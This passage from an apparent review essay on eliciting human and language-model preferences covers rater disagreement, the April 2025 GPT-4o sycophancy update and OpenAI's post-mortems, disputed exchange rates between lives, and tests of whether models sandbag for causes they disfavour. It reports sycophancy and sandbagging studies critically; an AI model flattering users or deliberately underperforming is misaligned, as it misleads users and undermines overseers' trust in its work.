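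Some of the disagreement also comes from differences between people. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's comparisons with the combined view of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7 per cent agreement. The same scoring gives 63.1 per cent agreement between ratings and comparisons (40.6 + 45.0 / 2), so the two formats agreed about as well as people who had used the same format. These figures are only roughly comparable, since the labels may have been combined differently, but they give little reason to think that the format itself added much disagreement.

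Bansal and colleagues also found that the format can affect which chatbot appears better. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5-Turbo because human labels were too expensive. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. When people judged by comparison, the ratings-based model's picks beat an older OpenAI model's answers 39.2 per cent of the time and the comparison-based model's picks did so 45.1 per cent of the time, against 33.9 per cent for an answer picked at random. When people judged by rating, the improvements over a random answer were 5 percentage points for the ratings-based model and 4.3 for the comparison-based one, so the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared. A developer who trained on comparisons would therefore have seen a larger improvement when testing with comparisons than with ratings.

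### Who gives the feedback

Labels can also differ because the people who give them want different things. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses on age, ethnicity and gender. Participants described their values, talked to chatbots about subjects they chose, and scored the answers, producing 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. All participants spoke English and came from an online platform for paid work, and the sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

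Different groups tended to raise different subjects. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region. Because some models are better on some subjects, these differences could make one group's scores look unusual even if everyone judged the same answer alike. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by using equal numbers of neutral, value-related and controversial conversations per person. They also compared people with different beliefs who had asked the same question, such as whether God exists, and found that they still preferred different answers.

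Model rankings varied by region. One model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and another rose seven places among those from Africa. But rankings also changed considerably from one random sample of 100 people to the next, so shifts of this size in small groups may be partly due to chance.

The choice of raters affected who benefited. Kirk and colleagues simulated a developer who picks the model with the highest average score among 100 Americans. Compared with a representative sample, an all-white sample led the developer to a model that suited the population as a whole slightly better but non-white participants worse. No model could satisfy most people. The most popular one in the American sample had a 45 per cent chance of being someone's first choice when shown beside three randomly chosen others.

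### Which answers people can choose from

Even a representative group of raters can express a preference only if one of the available answers fits it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all four replies the chatbot offers are secular, collecting more labels will not reveal this difference.

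To measure the problem, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. For most prompts, three of the answers represented the two ends and the middle of a scale of values, and the fourth was a standard answer from a Llama model. One scale ran from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and another from an emphasis on security ("survival") to an emphasis on personal freedom ("self-expression"). The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1, leaving out choices of the standard answer, and averaged each person's scores on each scale.

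Within every country, people's averages varied widely around the middle. The 21 language models tested almost always wrote English answers closer to the secular and self-expression ends of the two scales. Only 41 per cent of people had averages at least as high as the lowest model's on both scales. Only 15 per cent of sets of four answers from the same model included at least one that expressed traditional values. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60 per cent.

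Some of the variation between people is probably noise. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts covered these two scales, so each average is based on roughly seven choices. Someone who picked at random among the three selected answers would average 0.5, give or take about 0.15, so people with no view on these questions would also be spread around the middle. The models' averages should vary less simply because they came from all the prompts. But noise does not explain why the models were concentrated towards one end of each scale, which is the more important finding for anyone collecting feedback.

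Zhang and colleagues used the request for diverse answers to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so researchers can see how opinions on the same answers differ.

### Different values or different meanings

When two groups disagree about whether an answer is helpful, they may want different things from a chatbot or may understand the word "helpful" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. A developer could offer each group a different chatbot if they want different things, but if they only understand the word differently, it is better to reword the question.

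Repeating the question cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a person who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will answer consistently. Researchers call this problem a lack of measurement invariance, and they test for it by comparing people from different groups who give similar answers to related questions. Suppose two groups agree on how accurate, clear and sympathetic a set of answers is, but one group scores the answers 20 points lower for helpfulness. The groups seem to see the answers the same way, so a different understanding of "helpful" is a likely source of the gap. The developer could then ask more specific questions instead, such as whether the answer gave the user something to do next.

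PRISM contains some of the information needed for such a comparison. After each conversation, people rated their favourite first answer on qualities such as factuality, creativity and helpfulness, and then rated how much each quality had mattered to their choice. If two groups agree that an answer was creative but only one group chose it for that reason, they probably have different values. If they disagree about whether the same answer was helpful, they may understand the word differently. People's ratings of most qualities correlated strongly with how much they said those qualities mattered, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Both sets of ratings correlated only weakly with what people had called important in a survey before the conversations.

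Written explanations can also help, and 44 per cent of the judgements in Community Alignment have one. In the example about loss, one person might reject an answer because they want practical help and it does not say where to find a counsellor, while another might object to its values because it mentions God. But people write these explanations after they have chosen, and the kidney studies found that the reasons people report do not always match the pattern of their choices.

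### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Ordinary users also give feedback on chatbots by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, after adding these clicks to its training. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the more detailed of its two post-mortems, the model flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

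OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as another signal and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

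Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up 30 per cent of the total reward, the frank answer gets the higher total, 0.74 to 0.62. At 60 per cent, the flattering answer does, 0.74 to 0.68. The added weight on approval makes training favour flattery, even though the raters and the answers are the same.

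The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks before release:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model, and OpenAI compared their clicks, preferences and use of ChatGPT with those of other users. They seemed to like it.
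- Expert testers talked to the model themselves. Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not specifically report sycophancy.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' unease, even though it had done well in the other tests. It released the update because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

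OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives in every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday it published its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison criticised that post as "relatively thin" but welcomed the second post-mortem, comparing it to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

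OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but neither post-mortem includes figures for how much each change contributed. In the second, OpenAI describes its findings as an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the problem. It also says that the model's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. The incident is therefore stronger evidence about OpenAI's checks, which missed the problem, than about the effect of the thumbs-up signal alone.

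### What a thumbs-up measures

It was wrong to assume that users' immediate approval of an answer shows how good the answer is for them. The two often go together, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a user can enjoy being told that a risky plan is brilliant and regret the advice months later. A thumbs-up would accurately record how the user felt at the time but would be a poor guide to whether the chatbot should have given that answer.

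Checking whether people label the same answer consistently would not have found this problem. If users reliably approve of flattery, their labels will be stable and look like genuine preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit of consistency checks. Adding more users would not help either, because many would share the tendency.

The A/B test relied partly on the same clicks as the training signal, so a model trained to earn approval was likely to do well in it whether or not its advice was good. OpenAI had asked the expert testers to judge instead whether the model's behaviour was helpful, respectful and in line with the company's published principles. Their reports were vague, but they were the only evidence in the review that did not depend on whether users liked the answers or on tests that left out sycophancy.

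In its two post-mortems, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and hands-on testing, and add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delaying a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to add a trial with volunteer users before some releases. The sycophancy tests most directly address the gap between what users like and what is good, since they can mark an answer as bad even if users like it. The volunteer trial will help only if OpenAI asks for more than approval, for example by asking people weeks later whether they acted on the advice and how it turned out.

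## GPT-4o's apparent exchange rates between human lives

Researchers also use preference elicitation to study what trained language models prefer. In February 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o was willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They calculated these rates from GPT-4o's choices between pairs of outcomes. GPT-4o never stated the rates, and it may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly.

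### From choices to an exchange rate

Each question briefly describes two outcomes, such as different numbers of people from two countries being saved from a terminal illness, and asks, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model can answer only "A" or "B". The researchers ask each question 20 times, ten times with the options in each order, and count how often the model picks each outcome.

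They then fit a Thurstone model, the kind of random-utility model that Noothigattu and colleagues used for self-driving cars. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for inconsistent answers:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)).

If x's average utility is 0.7 higher than y's and both standard deviations are 0.5, GPT-4o should pick x about 84 per cent of the time. To ask fewer questions, the researchers use active learning, which favours pairs that seem close in utility and whose outcomes have rarely appeared in earlier questions. The main experiment used 500 outcomes of many kinds and covered 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs.

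For the exchange rates, the researchers fit a curve to each group's utilities:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

Here N is the number of people saved, b is the utility of saving one person, and the slope a measures how strongly the model responds to larger numbers. Saving ten people instead of one adds as much utility as saving 100 instead of ten. Mazeika and colleagues report that this curve often fits very well, and leave out groups for which it fits badly.

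The exchange rate comes from finding the numbers of lives at which two groups have equal utility. If both curves have the same slope and the values of b differ by g, then

exchange rate = exp(g / a).

The table shows this calculation for some invented values.

| Slope a | Rate if g = 0.6 | Rate if g = 0.7 | Rate if g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 16.4 | 24.5 |

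*All values are invented for illustration.*

With a gap of 0.7, the rate is about 2 when the slope is 1 and about 4 when it is 0.5. A flat curve turns a small gap into a large ratio because each extra life adds little utility, so it takes many to make up the difference. A flat curve also magnifies errors. If the estimate of that 0.7 gap is off by 0.1, the rate hardly changes with a slope of 1, but with a slope of 0.25 it could be anywhere from 11 to 25.

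A rate of ten to one can therefore come from a strong preference between two groups or from a weak response to the number of lives. The first fault would be prejudice, while the second would lead a model to undervalue large rescues regardless of who the people were.

The rate also depends on the number of lives if the slopes differ, and a single published rate can't show this variation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the curve for group X is 0.5 ln N + 0.7 and the curve for group Y is 0.6 ln N. One life in X is then worth 3.2 in Y, but 100 lives in X are worth only 149 in Y, and 1,000 lives in X are worth about 1,000 in Y.

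### How coherent the choices are

These calculations make sense only if the choices at least roughly fit a single utility scale. Mazeika and colleagues tested this in 18 open and 5 proprietary models, using the 500 general outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. For comparison, they applied the same procedure to answers chosen by simulated coin toss.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Coin-tosser |
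|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers for the more frequent choice | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Held-out accuracy of the fitted utilities | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Chance that three outcomes form a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% |

A cycle is a circular preference, which no single utility scale can represent. All three measures improved as models became more capable, judged by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. MMLU scores correlated at 0.76 with held-out accuracy and at 0.87 with the average share of responses that went to the more frequent choice. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

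Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes on some of the models. These are simple formulas for predicting an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. The probes did little better than chance on a Llama model with about a billion parameters, but on one with 70 billion they were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities.

This is good evidence that the larger models do not answer at random. Mazeika and colleagues also conclude that the models have value systems of their own, which is harder to establish. The held-out pairs used the same question as the fitting pairs, so high accuracy shows reliability within one elicitation protocol. People's prices for bets were also highly regular, yet they were inconsistent with the same people's choices.

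As in the kidney surveys, accuracy depends on the mix of questions. Many of the 500 outcomes differ enormously in importance, which makes choices between them easy to predict. Accuracy of 92 per cent on the whole set is therefore little evidence of accuracy on choices between lives in Japan and lives in the United States.

More capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is one reason. If so, the models may partly be reproducing a view of which events are good news that they learned from the same texts, which would not require each model to have goals of its own.

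### Whether the question is about a trade

The phrase "willing to trade" suggests that saving one group means letting the other die, but the original question doesn't include that condition. It describes the two outcomes as observations about the state of the world, so a model could read it as asking which news would be better to hear.

A critic of the paper tested this informally by rerunning the released code with the question reworded so that each option included what happened to both groups. For example, GPT-4o had to choose between an outcome where 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die and one where 500 Muslims are saved and 600 Christians die. Its exchange rates became much more equal.

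| Exchange rate | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives per Nigerian life | 11.7 | 2.0 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Christian lives per Muslim life | 9.4 | 1.8 |

*The rates are from the informal rerun, which gave somewhat lower figures than the published ones even with the original question.*

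The groups stayed in the same order, although the critic was unsure whether the remaining differences were more than noise. This was one person's rerun, without the checks of a published study, but the change is large and easy to test.

Under the news interpretation, unequal answers do not necessarily show prejudice. Suppose the news is that someone has recovered from malaria. In Nigeria, where the disease is common, this is good news. In the United States, it may also mean that there has been an outbreak, so someone who valued both lives equally could reasonably prefer to hear the news from Nigeria.

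Mazeika replied that the question was meant to make the model judge each observation against an assumed baseline, so a question that spells out who dies describes different states of the world and need not produce the same utilities. He also pointed out that terminal illness, unlike malaria, occurs everywhere, so hearing that some patients in a country had it would not be news. In the paper, Mazeika and colleagues list the unstated baseline as a limitation. For example, a model that already believes cancer has been cured may assign little utility to hearing that it has.

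This reply explains why the two questions could get different answers, but it weakens the claim about trading lives. If the original question measures reactions to news, the reworded one is closer to what most readers would understand by an exchange rate, and it produces a much smaller figure. The point about terminal illness answers the malaria example but doesn't explain why the rates fell so far in the rerun.

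Mazeika and colleagues had tested other changes of wording themselves. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the question and replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. They also placed the questions in the middle of long software-engineering tasks. In GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the utilities from these versions correlated strongly with one another.

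These tests make it unlikely that the general ranking depends on superficial details. But utilities can correlate highly across many outcomes even when a few small gaps between them change a lot. In an invented example, suppose that the number of lives makes utilities vary with a standard deviation of 1 and that nationality adds a separate variation of 0.3. If a new wording cuts the variation from nationality to 0.1 and changes nothing else, the two sets of utilities still correlate at 0.98, but an exchange rate of 10 falls to about 2.2. To rule this out, the robustness tests would have to compare the exchange rates themselves.

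### Allowing indifference

Another challenge concerns the forced choice. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another. They used the 11 countries from the original analysis, presented every pair in both directions and repeated the test three times. In one version, GPT-4o answered on a four-point scale from strongly preferring one option to strongly preferring the other. The other version added "No preference" as a middle option.

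On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, as in the original study. On the five-point scale, it answered "No preference" every time, so all 11 countries had the same score. Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent preferences largely result from how the researchers asked the question.

Mazeika and colleagues describe forced choice as a common technique for eliciting preferences. Mazeika has added that a random-utility model can represent indifference, because a language model with no preference should pick each outcome about half the time when results from both orders of presentation are combined. This answers the objection that a forced choice must create a preference where none exists. It also complicates Khan and colleagues' interpretation, because an indifferent GPT-4o should also have given every country about the same score on the four-point scale.

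GPT-4o may have slight leanings that affect its answer only when it cannot call the options equal. Or its training may have taught it to answer "No preference" whenever a question compares the worth of different people, whatever its other choices imply. Many people show a similar split, favouring women in forced choices about car crashes but preferring a policy of equal treatment. Forced choice can therefore mislead researchers about people in the same way, so the fact that it is standard practice is a weak defence of using it.

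Khan and colleagues' test cannot distinguish these possibilities because every question compared one life with one other. A better test would offer "No preference" in a choice between one Japanese person and five Americans. If GPT-4o values all lives equally, it should save the five. If it values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, it should save the one. If it has only learned to avoid such comparisons, it should answer "No preference" again.

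Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they also averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates. Their four-point results therefore confirm that a forced choice produces unequal treatment, but they don't show that the inequality is close to ten to one.

### Cultural surveys given to models

The test of GPT-4o was part of a wider study of whether surveys can show which culture a language model's values resemble. Researchers often give models survey questions written for people and compare the answers with national averages. Khan and colleagues tried several versions of this method with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

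The researchers first took 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the presentation. For example, one version listed the answers from "Very important" to "Not at all important", and another reversed the list. They also varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. Reversing the list could therefore lead a researcher to conclude that a model resembles a different country.

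The researchers then looked for cultural preferences in a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting styles, such as an individualist and a collectivist one, and the five models judged 600 pairs of these letters. Khan and colleagues varied four features of the task:

- whether the model compared two letters or rated each one separately
- whether the scale had four, five or six points
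- whether the model played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach
- whether it had to give reasons before its rating

They tested each change on six cultural dimensions, and 13 of the 24 tests showed a significant difference at the 1 per cent level. Some of the changes are less trivial than reversing a list. A job applicant and a hiring manager might reasonably look for different things in a letter, so a model that answers differently in the two roles is not necessarily inconsistent, but the effect of the scale is harder to justify.

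Asking models to imitate people from a particular country did not solve the problem. With a simple instruction, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. An automatic search for a better prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. Some of the distance may arise because national averages smooth out individual differences and tend to lie close together, while a model has to pick one answer to each question. A randomly chosen citizen might also be further from the national average than another country's average is.

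Khan and colleagues also found that when they grouped countries by their scores on one or two of the six cultural dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six little better than chance. This was true of the human data as well as the models' answers, so it is a problem with short cultural surveys in general. The instability under changes of format is a problem more specific to models. It doesn't show that every survey of a model is worthless, and Khan and colleagues accept that the answers may be stable in some narrower settings.

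### What order effects mean

When forced to choose between two outcomes, some models pick option "A" (or "B") regardless of which outcome it describes. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference. When GPT-4o chose between a sum of money and a car, the order of the options mattered only when they were close in value. It answered "A" in both orders when the sum was $3,000, but it took the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000.

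As further evidence, they report that averaging over the two orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices in many models. But averaging would help whatever caused the order effect, even if a model simply gave too much weight to whichever option it read first. The car example is better evidence, although it is only one example.

Averaging also doesn't cancel an order effect completely. Suppose GPT-4o would choose x over y 84 per cent of the time without any influence from position, which is a score difference of 1 in the Thurstone formula. Suppose also that a strong pull towards the first option adds 2 to that option's score, a figure invented for illustration. GPT-4o would then choose x 99.9 per cent of the time when it came first and 16 per cent when it came second. The average is 58 per cent, so a fairly strong preference looks like near-indifference. Averaging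 preserves the direction of the preference but understates its strength, and the exchange rates depend on strength. The distortion could raise or lower a rate because it affects both the gaps between groups and the slopes of their curves.

An order effect can also occur because a model doesn't understand the question. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. Some of the 960 prompts set a deadline of one to five years. In those prompts, the smaller sum was the correct answer because only it could arrive in time.

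Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the sum that would arrive too late 47 to 53 per cent of the time. Its answers depended mainly on the position of the options and hardly at all on the size of the reward. Averaging over both orders would make the model appear indifferent between a payment that meets the deadline and one that misses it, but it seems more likely that the model failed to use the deadline.

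Without a deadline, the same model had a stable preference regardless of the order of the options. Testing a model for order effects on one question therefore doesn't rule them out on another, even when the two are almost identical.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the test to 30 models. Only leading commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, answered correctly 95 to 100 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models reached this accuracy with a crude rule that failed for more distant deadlines. The overall pattern fits Mazeika and colleagues' finding that order effects become rarer in more capable models. Their explanation may well be right for GPT-4o, but an even split between the two orders is not enough to show indifference in every model.

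### Reasoning and newer models

GPT-4o had to answer these questions with a single letter, so it could not reason in writing first. Mazeika has said that letting a model reason before it answers brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. He compares this to the difference between people's quick reactions and their considered judgements. The NeurIPS version of the paper contains no such results, so it is hard to tell how large the effect is or which models show it.

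If he is right, this partly answers the critics and partly agrees with them. It suggests that the unequal rates describe quick answers, and that a model that thinks before deciding would treat people more equally. But it also means that GPT-4o has no single exchange rate, since the rate depends on how much the model writes before choosing. The quick answers would still matter wherever a developer uses a model without reasoning to save time or money.

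Reasoning does not always make answers more moderate or more accurate. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' experiments, one small model became more impatient when it wrote out its reasoning, while a somewhat larger one became unusually patient. In Khan and colleagues' hiring task, asking for reasons changed some cultural preferences more than any other change of format did. A developer who wants to know how a reasoning model treats different groups should therefore test it with reasoning rather than assume that the bias has disappeared.

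Informal reruns of the original method on newer models have also found unequal exchange rates between groups, so the inequality is not unique to GPT-4o, although Grok 4 apparently came closer to equality. These reruns have the same weaknesses as the original study. Models also gave very different values to "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", although the two phrases describe the same people, which makes this result especially hard to interpret as a value placed on lives. The second phrase usually appears in more hostile writing, and the models may have learned to associate it with bad outcomes. Comparing several names for each group would help show how much of an exchange rate comes from the people and how much from the wording.

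## Whether a language model's stated choices predict what it does

Mazeika and colleagues' method can predict how a language model will choose between two outcomes it has not compared before. But developers who worry about a model's values usually want to know how it will behave, for example whether it will do worse work for a cause it dislikes or steer users towards a favourite charity. Research on people gives some reason to doubt that stated choices predict such behaviour, since lottery and patience tests predict everyday behaviour poorly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats the link between self-reports and behaviour as something to establish before relying on questionnaires.

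A model that chooses consistently may only have a stable disposition to answer one kind of question in a certain way. It may instead have a preference that also guides similar decisions, but only in some contexts. Or it may have a motive, and work towards the outcome it prefers even when nobody has asked it to choose.

### Offering a preferred outcome for good work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested directly whether models' preferences motivate them. They first had seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, choose between outcomes involving religions, animal species, countries or political policies. Except for the policies, each outcome was a number of lives saved, such as 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from one country. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at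 least 88.9 per cent for every model and subject.

Much of this accuracy probably comes from easy comparisons, since the models almost always assigned higher utility to saving more members of the same group. But the rankings contained biases that developers presumably did not intend. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people from Western Europe.

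The researchers then gave the models four kinds of writing task. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's piece won. The model wrote one piece for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. The two prompts were otherwise identical. Three other language models, which could not see the promised outcome, picked the better piece or declared a tie.

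| Comparison | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Instruction to try hard against no such instruction | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

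*Each percentage is the share of untied comparisons won by the version named first.*

Pieces written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the untied comparisons (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). The models might already have been doing their best, or the judges might have been unable to tell good work from bad, so Zhou and Ackerman ran a second comparison on the same kinds of task. Both prompts promised money for a children's hospital, but one also urged the model to make its best effort. The pieces written with this instruction won 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect the improvement.

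When the researchers also compared pieces written for preferred outcomes with the ordinary children's hospital pieces, those for preferred outcomes won 48.6 per cent of the time. This makes it unlikely that the models were already doing their best work for both preferred and dispreferred outcomes. The instruction to try hard also lengthened incident reports by 66 words on average, while a preferred outcome lengthened them by fewer than two.

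### What the null result leaves open

The second comparison shows only that the models could write better when told to try hard, since an instruction is not an incentive. The harmful outcomes are a closer test of whether a promised consequence can affect the models' work. Attaching a harmful outcome made the writing worse, even after the researchers removed outright refusals, so the models did not simply ignore the sentence about funding.

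But Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the worse writing may be a mild form of refusal. They also did not measure where these causes fall on the models' own utility scales. If the causes rank far below anything in the main experiment, outcomes might affect a model's work only when they are very bad.

The experiment does not rule out a small effect. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and dispreferred outcomes ended in a tie. At the upper end of the confidence interval, the preferred outcome would produce the better piece in roughly 25 of every 100 pairs and the worse piece in 21. The preferred outcome did not reliably win more often when the difference in utility was larger, although its win rate was highest, at 57.3 per cent, in the 10 per cent of pairs with the largest differences. The regression does not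 rule out a rise of about two-thirds in the odds of winning between the smallest difference and the largest.

A model might also have real preferences and still work equally hard whatever the reward. Developers train assistants to be helpful across a wide range of requests, and a conscientious translator would work just as well if her fee went to a charity she liked less. The lack of an effect shows that these models' rankings, including the biased ones, are a poor guide to how well they write, but not that the models are indifferent between the outcomes.

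Letting the models reason before writing essays did not change the result, and further tests on exam questions and coding problems also showed no reliable advantage for preferred outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models because of the cost, and they accept that preferences could affect behaviour in other settings.

### Advice, refusals and persistence

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found more of a connection when they looked at other kinds of behaviour. They were interested in sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. A model can sandbag in pursuit of its own goals only if its preferences influence what it does. Earlier studies had usually told models how to act, so their results could have come from the models following instructions.

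According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. This makes sense if preferences carry over mainly to decisions that resemble the original question. Asking a model which charity to recommend is almost the same as asking which it favours, but writing a better essay to earn money for that charity also requires the model to connect its effort with the reward and act on that connection.

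The result on advice matters even if a model's preferences never affect its effort. If many users ask the same model where to donate, a small lean towards one charity could move a lot of money, and none of those users would see what it would have recommended with different preferences.

*Value Leakage* (2026) provides some evidence that preferences also affect effort. It reports that models' persistence in a multi-step agentic task depends on who will receive the resulting donation. Persistence may be a more sensitive measure than quality because a model can stop early without writing anything visibly worse. But if some recipients seem more harmful than others, the result could have the same explanation as Zhou and Ackerman's findings on harmful outcomes. A difference in persistence between two equally acceptable charities would be better evidence of a motive.

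### When the model can decline to choose

Other researchers compare a model's stated preferences, the values it endorses in general, with its revealed preferences. In these studies, revealed preferences are usually only the model's answers about what it would do in an imaginary dilemma.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They measured stated preferences by asking the models which of two values should generally take priority, and revealed preferences by having them choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, such as one faced by an AI system that monitors a clinical trial. Each choice of action counted as a win for the values behind it and a loss for those behind the other action. The researchers ranked the values by each method and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists,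 which is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

When the models had to choose in both the stated questions and the dilemmas, the correlations between the two varied widely. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer the stated questions with "equal" or "it depends", and left those answers out of the ranking. The correlation rose in most models, and for Llama 3.1 405B it went from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

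Both changes result from which answers the rankings include. Sixteen values make 120 pairs. Suppose a model has a clear priority in 40 of them and no view on the other 80. If it must pick a value in every pair, two-thirds of the wins and losses are arbitrary. If it can answer neutrally, most of those arbitrary answers disappear and the ranking depends mainly on its clear priorities. In this study, every model gave neutral answers to at least 48 per cent of the stated-preference questions.

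The option to answer neutrally also leaves too few dilemmas to compare. Some models answered neutrally almost every time, and the researchers left out only those that did so in more than 99 per cent of dilemmas. A model at that limit would have made a definite choice in only 30 of the 3,000 dilemmas, too few to rank 16 values with any confidence, and those 30 might be unusual. With so few choices to compare with the model's stated values, the resulting correlation near zero doesn't mean that the model contradicts them.

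A model's consistency score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which answers were permitted and what share were neutral. Whether more capable models appear more consistent also depends on the protocol. Among the 16 models with a score on a general index of capability, more capable models were more consistent when only the stated questions allowed neutral answers (a correlation of 0.58). There was no such relationship under the other two protocols (−0.20 and −0.04).

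Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make the models follow their own stated rankings by putting each model's ranking in its system prompt and instructing it to choose the action supported by the higher-ranked value. This rarely brought the models' choices closer to their stated rankings, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away. One possible reason is that several values support each action, which makes a strict order of 16 values hard to apply. The result also suggests that the models had not departed from their rankings merely because they failed to remember them.

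### Preferring a film and recommending it

A model's preference can stay stable when the question is reworded and still fail to predict its answer to a closely related question. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) asked eight models which of two films they preferred, using 200 films and 20,000 comparisons per model. Every model favoured films with critical acclaim but little commercial success over commercial hits without acclaim, choosing the acclaimed films in between 66 and 88 per cent of these comparisons.

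The researchers reworded the question for the larger model from each of the four developers, asking which film the model liked more or which was closer to its taste. The resulting rankings correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.88 on average. Repeating the original question with a new set of comparisons gave correlations of 0.83 to 0.93 across the eight models. Rewording therefore seems to have changed the rankings little more than repetition did.

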